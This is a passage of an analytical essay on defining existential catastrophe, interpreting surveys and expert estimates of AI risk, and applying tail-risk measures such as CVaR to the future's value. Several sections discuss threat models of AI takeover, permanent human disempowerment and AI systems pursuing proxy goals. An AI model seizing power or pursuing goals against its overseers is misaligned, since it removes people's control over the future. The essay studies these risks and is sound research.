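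| Weight on suffering | Expected value before | After the dictatorship | Fall | Lost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 67% |
| 2 | 36 | −13.5 | 49.5 | 138% |
| 3 | 6 | −49 | 55 | 917% |
| 4 | −24 | −84.5 | 60.5 | −252% |

At weights of 2 and 3, the dictatorship is worse than painless extinction, so its lost share exceeds 100%. An earlier version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also allows outcomes below its lower reference point, which is the best that a highly capable AI could be expected to achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. An agent that deliberately pursued the opposite of the designer's wishes could do far worse.

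But the lost share jumps from 138% to 917% mainly because the benchmark shrinks from 36 to 6, and the dictatorship has little to do with it. The fall in expected value grows only from 49.5 to 55. Someone who reported only the lost share would make the disaster seem far greater.

### When the future is worth nothing, or less

At a weight of about 3.2, the future's expected value equals that of extinction, and the lost share is undefined. At higher weights, the formula gives wrong answers. With a weight of 4 and a threshold of 50%, the right side of the inequality is half of −24, or −12, so any event that lowers expected value by more than −12 counts as an existential catastrophe. That includes an event that changes nothing, which lowers expected value by 0, and an event that improves the future by 10 points, which lowers it by −10. Using the ratio instead of the inequality produces the opposite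 error. The dictatorship's lost share is −252%, which is below any positive threshold, so the dictatorship doesn't count.

Some people don't think premature extinction would be enormously bad, because they give priority to suffering or think humans do too much harm to animals. They may still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe of the relevant kind, so they need a different benchmark. Greaves thinks the right one depends on why they don't consider extinction bad. If the reason is harm to animals, for example, the benchmark could be the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would cut off, ignoring what those humans would do to other species.

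Replacing extinction with another reference point doesn't remove the problem. Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's performance with a world unrelated to human wishes, and they note that their definition makes sense only if the world without the agent is better than this unrelated world. They expect this to hold in realistic cases, but they construct an exception in which human activity makes things steadily worse. Their benchmark also requires choosing a programming language, which Greaves's formula does not. They define the unrelated world as the one with the shortest description, and the length of a description depends on the language. In Python, the program for a random arrangement of Minecraft blocks needs only about 12 symbols, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe a beautiful city in so few. Someone could in principle invent a language in which the ideal city had the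 shortest description, but they dismiss such languages as pathological.

Another proposal needs no lower reference point. When Linch (2021) asked on a forum *How would you define "existential risk"?*, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that no definition based on a fraction of expected value can be right, because after an earlier catastrophe has left almost nothing to lose, a minor event can remove all of the little expected value that remains. He suggested that a precise definition would have to look more like a fall of at least one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely possible values are spread around their average.

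In the original example, the standard deviation is 42. The dictatorship's fall of 44 is just above it, and the pandemic's fall of 1 is far below it. The proposal also deals with the oddity that losing a 1% chance of escape from a worthless regime counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right. If escape would be worth 100, the chance is worth 1 and the standard deviation is almost 10, so losing the chance is a fall of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The proposal also works when expected value is negative.

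However, the standard deviation can be so large that even extinction doesn't meet the definition. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity settles the galaxy, which is worth 10,000, and otherwise the future is worth 0. The expected value is 100 and the standard deviation is about 995. Extinction would lose all 100, which is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who think most of the future's value lies in a small chance of something vast therefore couldn't use this definition. It also fails when the future's expected value is undefined, because the standard deviation is then undefined too. Stein-Perlman himself didn't think a precise definition was useful, and preferred to talk about lost expected value directly, without deciding which losses get a special name.

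William Kiely, replying in the same thread, preferred a fixed standard, under which no existential catastrophe has happened if humanity can still reach an astronomically good future, even one far short of the best. He set the threshold at 10^30 units, where 10^9 units is the value of one year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020. A fixed threshold avoids dividing by zero, but it requires a natural zero and a unit of value, which Greaves's extinction benchmark had made unnecessary.

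### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Changing the weight on suffering from 1 to 4 changes which events count as catastrophes, and no observation could show that the change was wrong. Critics can fairly object that "existential catastrophe" then describes the speaker's values as much as the world. The extinction definition avoids this objection because it is purely descriptive.

Greaves answers by comparing how people with different values would use each sort of definition. If the definition is descriptive, they agree about which events count but disagree about how bad those events would be. If it is evaluative, they agree that an existential catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about which events would be one. They disagree just as much either way, and she doesn't think either sort of definition is clearly better for discussion. She suggests that scientists who want to keep value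 judgments out of their work use the evaluative concept to decide what is worth studying, then study it in descriptive terms. For example, someone could estimate how likely an AI-enabled regime is to last for a thousand years without judging how bad it would be.

Her answer is more useful for discussing existential risk than for estimating its probability. Two people who each put the risk at 10% may have different events in mind, and they couldn't tell this from the definition. The post *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* quotes an abstract in which researchers raise a similar concern, that such terms can be both normative and non-normative.

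A descriptive definition still depends partly on values, since someone has to choose what to describe. Extinction is one purely descriptive definition, and Tarsney and Thomas use another: a near-term event that drastically reduces the future population. Their definition suits their subject, how the value of a population depends on its size. It would also exclude a dictatorship that ruled over as many people as would have lived anyway.

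Sienicki and Sienicki come closer to a broad descriptive account of AI catastrophe. They give extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment separate probabilities of being avoided once a civilisation-scale AI-related disaster is under way. But they define collapse as losing "sufficient" capacity and disempowerment as losing "meaningful" influence, so somebody has to judge what counts as sufficient or meaningful. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise identifies the main danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. Such a loss of power is much easier to recognise than a fall in expected value. But under Greaves's definition, it might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems that took over had rich and happy lives and treated humans well.

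## How large a share must be lost, and what has been estimated for AI?

Two people who agree on every value and probability can still disagree about whether an AI disaster was an existential catastrophe if they set the threshold, α, at different levels. Greaves considers both 50% and 90% reasonable. Other people prefer 5% or 10%, a fixed standard that isn't a share, or no threshold. This disagreement affects how we should read estimates of AI risk, because respondents to most surveys estimate the probability of a very bad outcome without being told exactly how bad it has to be.

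### Where to set the threshold

The word "existential" suggests an outcome about as bad as extinction, and Ord requires that very little of our potential remain. Both favour a threshold near 90%. A high threshold also suits people who think AI failures would nearly always destroy almost all value. If they reserve the term for near-total losses, their listeners know how bad they expect the outcome to be.

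The drawback is that some enormous losses don't count, such as the 67% lost to the AI-backed dictatorship in the three-futures example. A threshold of 50% would include the dictatorship, which destroys more value than it leaves. But that cutoff is arbitrary, since a loss of 51% is hardly worse than a loss of 49%.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI would set the threshold much lower. He thinks that losing 10% of all the galaxies we could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe, and he has suggested calling losses of 5% or more "hyperastronomical catastrophes" in case others want to keep the older term for larger losses. In his experience, distinguishing a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss is useful more often than distinguishing a 90% loss from a 40% loss. He doesn't see the same jump between 40% and 90% for lost value as he does for deaths, where a disaster that kills 90% of people seems to him much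 more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse than one that kills 40%.

Bostrom's phrase "permanent and drastic" is compatible with thresholds far below 5%. He once calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. At that rate, a century's delay would lose at most one ten-millionth of the future's value. He evidently doesn't consider such a delay an existential catastrophe, but this rules out only the smallest thresholds.

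William Kiely avoids percentages by using a fixed standard, under which an event is an existential catastrophe only if it puts an astronomically good future out of reach. This is appealing because it sounds wrong to say that an existential catastrophe came before a future full of flourishing people. But suppose extinction is worth 0, and an event locks in a future worth 1 when we could have had one worth 100. The lock-in loses 99, and extinction afterwards would lose only 1 more. If the future worth 1 is already astronomically good, the lock-in isn't an existential catastrophe by Kiely's standard, even though it loses nearly everything that was at stake. Someone unsure which theory of value is right might still aim for a future that is good on many theories rather than the best on one, but that reason for caution doesn't make the loss any smaller.

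Zach Stein-Perlman would drop the threshold and talk only about how much expected value an event destroys. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, takes a similar view. He said on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021) that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and often thinks about the "expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost".

One advantage of having no threshold is that it doesn't matter how we divide history into events. Two successive losses of 40% leave 36% of the original value. At a threshold of 50%, neither loss is an existential catastrophe, but a single event that destroyed the same 64% would be. A threshold of 90% has the same problem, since two losses of 80% leave only 4%. Stein-Perlman's approach therefore seems better than any threshold for comparing risks. Its practical disadvantage is that people find it easier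 to say how likely a disaster is than to put a value on every intermediate outcome.

### Why a probability of catastrophe isn't an expected loss

The same beliefs can give different figures for the probability of failure, the share of value lost if AI goes badly, and the expected loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI goes well, which is worth 100, and a 10% chance that it goes badly but humanity survives, which is worth 20, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. The expected value is 92, so if AI goes badly, the lost share is 72 ÷ 92, or 78%. But compared with a world where AI is certain to go well, the expected loss is only 8%.

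The expected loss uses a different starting point from Greaves's formula. An expected value of 92 already includes the chance of failure. Success would raise it by 8 and failure would lower it by 72, and these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Anyone who says that AI makes the future 8% worse must be comparing it with a future without the danger, and should say which future that is.

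The same probability of catastrophe is also compatible with very different expected losses. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will destroy more than half the future's value, the expected loss could be anywhere from about 5% to about 55%. It is about 5% if the catastrophe would destroy just over half and AI would otherwise do no harm, and about 55% if the catastrophe would destroy everything and AI would otherwise destroy just under half. With a threshold of 90%, the range is 9% to 91%. These ranges assume that AI can't make the future better than the comparison or worse than extinction.

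The two numbers match only if AI destroys either all of the value or none of it. Many people who work on AI risk expect something close to that, which may be why they often treat the numbers as interchangeable.

### What two surveys of specialists asked

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one question, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety. In the other, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

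The 44 people who replied gave a median of 20% (mean about 30%) for too little research and a median of 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what people intended. Answers varied widely. On the research question, one respondent gave 1.9% and another gave 98%. On the question about intentions, the mean was 80% among MIRI staff and 28% among people who named another employer.

For the research question, Bensinger said respondents could compare our world with one in which ten thousand well-coordinated researchers worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI. He didn't say how much worse our future had to be to count as "drastically less" valuable. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained that the phrase could describe a future far better than the present that might have been better still, or one in which we destroy the world.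 They tried to choose a figure between the two readings, and would have given a higher one for the broad reading and a lower one for the narrow reading.

In the discussion, another reader asked whether the loss was relative or absolute, since even a future 99.9% as good as possible could fall short by an astronomically large amount. Bensinger had meant a relative loss. The reader suggested naming a percentage, or asking people directly what fraction of the future's value they expected to be lost. Bensinger agreed that he would probably name a percentage if he ran the survey again. He had left the wording vague because the difference between 50% and 80% wouldn't matter if AI failure almost always destroyed 98% or more of the future's value. This justifies the vague wording only if the respondents also thought failure would destroy nearly all of it, and he hadn't asked them.

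Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers a similar question in August 2020, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about developing, deploying or governing AI could have prevented it. The median probability of such a catastrophe was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

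This definition included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One reader objected that it combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The reply was that humanity could avoid either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. That is true, but under this definition someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who fears that humanity will be too cautious and forgo most of AI's benefits could both answer 10% while wanting opposite policies.

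The researchers also estimated how likely various scenarios were, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios described and 20% for "other scenarios", though every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. In one scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Whether losing "some" influence counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how large the loss must be, which the survey didn't specify.

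Clarke and his colleagues reported lower figures than Bensinger, even though they counted misuse and war as well as misaligned AI. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, about 19% of Bensinger's worked at MIRI, compared with 2% of Clarke's. Clarke's survey also offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" also sounds more likely than Clarke's "existential catastrophe", which some people may have read as extinction despite the instructions. Nobody has separated these effects, so we can't say how much of the gap came from the wording.

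Older surveys also have a problem with who replies. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed people with various claims to be AI experts between 2012 and 2014. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers at around 7%. People who think the whole issue is silly may not have responded.

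### Christiano's estimates

Christiano has given the kind of estimate that the reader of Bensinger's survey asked for, an expected loss. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he says that failure to align AI makes the future "10% worse than it would otherwise be in expectation", a figure he admits he made up. By alignment he means building AI that tries to do what we want, so the figure leaves out most other dangers from AI.

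Two years later Christiano told Filan that the figure was 10% or 20%. Filan asked whether this assumed that alignment had failed, but Christiano was averaging over success and failure. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. An expected loss of 10% would imply roughly a 10% chance of failure if every failure were that bad, but a 20% chance if the average failure destroyed only half the future's value.

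Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed estimates by people concerned about AI, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It listed 10–20% for Christiano, the same range he had given Filan as an expected loss. The list doesn't define the estimates, so we can't tell how much people disagree about the likelihood of disaster and how much about what would be lost.

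The same year, Christiano gave separate probabilities for dying and for having a bad future. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in that time. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the parts that make up the 46%. They appear below with invented figures for the share of value lost, to show how the threshold affects the result.

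| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Invented lost share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 80% | 17.6% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| **Total** | **46%** | | **about 36%** |

At a threshold of 50%, all three outcomes are existential catastrophes, and their total probability is 46%. The total probability of the outcomes that qualify falls to 31% at a threshold of 70% and 9% at 90%. The expected loss is 36% at every threshold, but it depends on the invented column, which Christiano didn't provide.

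He did say that his probability for most humans dying was fairly close to the fraction of humans he expected to die. We can't assume that the probability of losing most value is also close to the expected share of value lost, since an AI takeover that leaves people alive might leave a great deal of value or very little.

A reader commenting on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* objected to dividing futures into good ones and irreversibly messed-up ones. If AI kept an immortal dictator in power, things would clearly be going badly, but whether they stayed bad forever would depend on one person's psychology. Defining catastrophe by lost expected value avoids this problem, as it did in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B.

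These numbers are all rough. Christiano advised people to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

### Can many things each cost a tenth of the future?

When AI Impacts asked Christiano why his estimate was lower than other people's, part of his answer was that few things can destroy 10% of the future's expected value, because otherwise no value would be left. If each danger destroys 10% of the value the others leave, n dangers leave a fraction 0.9^n. Ten dangers leave 35%, twenty leave 12% and a hundred leave about 0.003%. We should therefore doubt that any particular thing is so destructive unless we have strong evidence that it is.

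The multiplication is valid only if the dangers are independent. Suppose instead that a hundred dangers would all occur in the same 10% of futures. Each alone would remove 10% of expected value, but all of them together would still remove only 10%. Dangers from AI may well overlap like this, since careless companies and weak governments would make several of them more likely at once.

The argument also has a gap, which readers noticed when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the conversation in his newsletter. The arithmetic shows that many such dangers would leave almost no expected value, but it doesn't rule out that the future is that bleak.

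A reply in the comments distinguishes fragile worlds, which face a hundred of these dangers, from robust worlds, which face none. Suppose we think each kind is equally likely to be ours. A fragile world keeps 0.003% of its value, so more than 99.99% of expected value lies in the robust case. Our choices matter far more there, so we should mostly act as if our world is robust.

But this argument is about where the expected value lies, and it doesn't change the 50% chance that our world is fragile. One commenter compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. You hit the ground in nearly all worlds, but most of the expected value lies in the few where there happens to be a net. It may make sense to plan for the net, but it would be wrong to say that you will probably be fine.

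Even as advice, the reply depends on the details. With ten dangers instead of a hundred, a fragile world keeps 35% of its value, and the robust case accounts for only 74% of the total value. Another commenter pointed out that if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort makes no difference there, so we should act as if our world is fragile.

The argument seems sound as a reason not to believe in dozens of separate 10% dangers. It gives little reason to doubt the danger from AI in particular, because there is room for several such dangers and nobody picked AI at random from a list of everything that could happen. Christiano still arrived at 10%. More of his optimism came from what he called "saving throws", or ways things could turn out fine. There may be no serious problem, ordinary effort may solve it, researchers may work out a solution on paper in advance, people may refuse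 to build AI that would destroy what they value, or even unaligned AI might not be so bad. He noted that these chances are correlated, since people too incompetent to solve the problem may also be too incompetent to avoid building the dangerous system.

### Surveys and estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys mostly ask about death or loss of control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about both in October 2025. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have thought loss of control was likely without thinking destruction was. These figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of how probable either outcome is.

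In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and later scores them, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article. This threshold counts only deaths, so it would exclude a permanent AI takeover that killed no one.

The estimates that made headlines in September 2026 were of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", although he added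 that nobody knows how to estimate it. If extinction would destroy nearly all of the future's value, a 10% chance of it alone implies an expected loss of about 10%. Slower disasters and those that people survive could add to that, so Hubinger's estimate of the total expected loss might be much higher than Christiano's.

Surveys of AI researchers reveal less about the size of the loss. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could hold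 that view because they expect a small chance of total loss or a large chance of moderate loss.

Some critics reject the whole exercise. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, replies that knowing whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk is important. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, tells Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus would be far harder than designing one. His objection is a reason to lower estimates of extinction, but it matters less for a permanent dictatorship because that could happen without a virus.

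Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same Scripps News article that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. An estimated 10% chance of extinction within a decade barely meets that standard, since humanity's survival wouldn't disprove it. But we can at least score forecasters on many predictions about AI and deaths, and give less weight to those who do badly. We can't score an estimated expected loss of 36% this way, because even in ten years nobody will be able to measure how much the future was worth.

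## How does a tail-loss measure differ from expected loss?

An expected loss of 36% could mean that AI has a 36% chance of destroying the whole future, or that it is certain to destroy 36% of the future. Tail-loss measures distinguish these cases because they depend only on the worst outcomes.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let L be the share of the future's value that AI destroys in a particular outcome, compared with a future in which AI does no harm. For now, assume that nothing is worse than extinction, so L can't exceed 100%. Let q be the fraction of outcomes that we count as the worst, such as 5%. Value at risk marks the point where that fraction begins:

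VaR(q) = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − q

If the value at risk at the 5% level, or VaR(5%), is 30%, there is at least a 95% chance that AI will destroy no more than 30% of the future's value. VaR(5%) would be the same whether the loss in the remaining cases was 31% or 100%. It can also miss risks that add up when AI systems are assessed separately. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 4% chance of destroying 30% of the future's value. Each has a VaR(5%) of zero, because 4% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one of them does the damage is 7.8%, so together they have a VaR(5%) of 30%.

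Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss within the worst fraction:

CVaR(q) = (1/q) × ∫₀^q VaR(u) du

The integral adds up the value at risk for every fraction u from 0 to q, and dividing by q turns the total into an average. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) gives "expected shortfall" and "expected tail loss" as other names for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) lists as an advantage that CVaR measures losses beyond value at risk. Another advantage is that the CVaR of two risks together is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs. If q is 100%, the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the expected loss.

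### Two policies

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy A allows the release of a powerful AI system that has a 2% chance of destroying the whole future and will otherwise do no harm. Policy B permanently gives up some uses of AI, which is certain to reduce the future's value by 10%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 10% |
| VaR(5%) | 0% | 10% |
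| CVaR(5%) | 40% | 10% |

Policy A is better by expected loss but worse by CVaR. Its worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% in which we lose everything and 3% in which we lose nothing, so its CVaR, the average loss across that 5%, is (2 × 100 + 3 × 0) ÷ 5, or 40%.

To calculate CVaR for policy A, we average the losses over the worst 5% of outcomes, including just enough harmless outcomes to fill that 5%. The Fields Institute's *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the "atom" of probability at zero loss. A common shortcut instead defines CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at least as large as the value at risk. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains that this works when losses vary continuously. It fails for policy A because the value at risk is zero and every outcome is at least that bad, so the shortcut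 averages over all outcomes and gives 2%. Counting only losses above zero is also wrong, and gives 100%.

The ranking also depends on q, which the mathematics doesn't determine. Policy A's CVaR is 100% for the worst 2% of outcomes, 20% for the worst tenth and 10% for the worst fifth. If we look at more than the worst fifth, policy A is better again.

### Where CVaR stops changing

Now suppose the chance that policy A destroys everything is higher or lower than 2%.

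| Chance of losing everything | Expected loss | CVaR(5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 6% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Once the chance of total loss reaches 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes are all total losses, so CVaR can't rise any further. A safety programme that cut the risk from 50% to 6% would be extremely valuable, but it wouldn't lower this CVaR at all.

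Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is in this range, as are the median answers to Bensinger's survey, though the survey asked about a vaguer outcome. We could use the worst 60% of outcomes instead, which would give a CVaR of 10% for the 6% risk and 83% for the 50% risk. But that tail includes most of the distribution, so the result is close to an expected loss. CVaR is therefore more useful to somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely than to somebody who thinks it is quite likely.

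An alternative is to fix a cut-off for the loss, c, instead of a fraction of outcomes. The tail's contribution to expected loss is then

P(L > c) × E[L | L > c]

which is the probability of exceeding the cut-off times the average loss beyond it. With a cut-off of 50%, this is 2% for policy A and 0% for policy B. It would be 6% or 50% if those were the chances of losing everything, so it doesn't get stuck at 100%.

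*Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 1. Severe Events* (Frohwein and Lambert, 2000) studies the second factor, the average loss beyond a cut-off the decision-maker chooses. This average would be 100% for policy A even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, so we have to multiply it by the probability of a loss beyond the cut-off. The product ignores every loss below the cut-off, even a certain loss of 49% of the future. It also gives no extra weight to losses beyond the cut-off, because it is just their contribution to ordinary expected loss. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) works with a method that reports separate averages for frequent small losses, intermediate losses and rare severe ones. A decision-maker can then consider the severe losses without ignoring the rest, but still has to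 decide how much each average matters.

CVaR has a further problem when an analysis involves more than one decision. Analysts usually solve a decision tree by working backwards from the end, choosing the best option at each branch. Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events*, explain that this method fails for an average over a fixed worst fraction of outcomes, such as CVaR.

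Suppose a government wants to minimise CVaR(5%), the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. There is a 10% chance of a crisis in which it must choose between policies A and B, and no loss if the crisis never comes. Planning to choose A gives a 0.2% overall chance of losing everything, so its CVaR(5%) is 4%. Planning to choose B gives a 10% chance of losing 10%, so its CVaR(5%) is 10%. The government therefore plans to choose A. If the crisis comes, A has a 2% chance of losing everything, so its CVaR(5%) rises to 40%, while B's stays at 10%. The government switches to B, although it has learned nothing it hadn't planned for. Expected loss favours A both before and during the crisis.

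### From finance to AI

Rockafellar and Uryasev noted in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that their methods had uses outside finance. AI researchers now use CVaR to limit large losses from individual systems. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent learns to reduce the average of its largest losses, using statistical methods to extrapolate from bad outcomes to worse ones. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies CVaR to diffusion models, a type of generative AI.

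*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) comes closest to treating AI risk as a bank would treat its losses. Perrier's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and takes them to customers. He compares the risks of the whole process before and after robots replace the human pickers. Since there is little data on how AI fails, he starts from records of similar machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. This is reasonable for a warehouse, where data will eventually correct the guess, but there are no similar records for the loss of humanity's future.

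No published proposal seems to calculate CVaR for the share of the future's value that AI might destroy. The two-policy example does this, and so takes a tool from finance and insurance well beyond its established uses.

Other ideas borrowed from finance concern different quantities. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover AI disasters too large for ordinary insurers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes "Effective Compute-at-Risk", which is a model's training compute multiplied by scores for its autonomy and reach. Its name resembles value at risk, but it doesn't include a distribution of losses. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which is an average over all outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its open problems how to set limits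 on acceptable risk that relate to actual harms.

Machine-learning researchers often use "tail risk" in yet another sense. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses an AI engineering assistant that should never suggest, for example, building a doomsday device. A "catastrophe detector", C, labels each suggestion as catastrophic or not. The tail risk is P(C(M(x))), the probability that the assistant, M, responds to a project description, x, with a suggestion that C labels catastrophic.

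The probability of a catastrophic suggestion may be so small that billions of tests would never produce an example, so the researchers hope to estimate it from the structure of the network. Suppose a suggestion is catastrophic only if 20 features of the network are active at once. If each is independently active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. In their experiments so far, methods that use the network's structure haven't beaten a standard sampling technique.

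This tail risk, like any probability of catastrophe, doesn't measure how much would be lost. With CVaR, we fix the probability and then measure the size of the loss.

### Catastrophe as a threshold

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* describes several attempts by philosophers and economists to separate catastrophes from ordinary losses with a threshold. The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic for someone if its utility, meaning how desirable it is to them, is at or below some number. Some economists, including Martin and Pindyck, define a catastrophe as an event that pushes consumption below a certain level or reduces it by a certain amount. Peterson's threshold applies to the outcome's utility, while Greaves's α applies to a fall in expected value. An AI-backed dictatorship that soon collapsed might therefore be a catastrophe by her definition but not by his.

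Peterson's definition also depends on what we count as one outcome. When a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, the regional governor called it a catastrophe, although more people die on Austria's roads every year. If we count a year's road deaths as a single outcome, perhaps because they result from one decision about speed limits, they might be a catastrophe too. Similarly, a million small harms from AI might or might not be a catastrophe, depending on whether we add them together.

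Stefánsson notes that, for anyone who maximises expected utility, a catastrophic outcome affects the choice only through its utility and probability, like every other outcome. Peterson has also proved that giving special weight to catastrophes defined by a utility threshold violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory. Rejecting the full theory is therefore not enough to defend that weighting.

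The decision theorist Ralph Keeney compares risks without setting a threshold. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, he calls the one with more deaths at a lower probability "more catastrophic". We can apply the same idea to the future's value. A 10% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as policy B but is more catastrophic, and its CVaR(5%) is 100%, compared with 10% for policy B. Keeney's definition doesn't rank policies A and B, because their expected losses differ.

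One reason to give bad outcomes extra weight is that, under expected utility theory, reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 51% to 50% is worth as much as reducing it from 1% to zero. Stefánsson suggests that we might doubt this. CVaR(5%) treats the two reductions in an extremely different way, since eliminating a 1% chance of total loss lowers it by 20 points, while going from 51% to 50% doesn't change it. Expected utility theory also implies that we should accept some small chance of extinction in return for raising world GDP by 0.1%. Many people find this hard to accept, though they might cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which slightly increases their risk of dying.

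All these calculations require probabilities, and Stefánsson thinks we have no reliable ones for existential risk from AI. Experts will often name a figure but would readily admit that it is a guess. If the guess for policy A is wrong by one percentage point, its expected loss is wrong by one point and its CVaR(5%) by 20 points.

### Risk aversion and the case for preventing extinction

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a less abrupt way to give bad outcomes more weight. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) introduces it by rewriting expected utility. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, u₁, and add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far:

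EU = u₁ + P(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces each probability P with R(P), where the function R represents someone's attitude to risk. R must be continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x², a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%.

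Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the expected utilities are 49 and 50, but it seems rational to choose the 49. If she weights the probability of seeing 100 species by R(x) = x², the 1/2 becomes 1/4 and the gamble is worth only 25.

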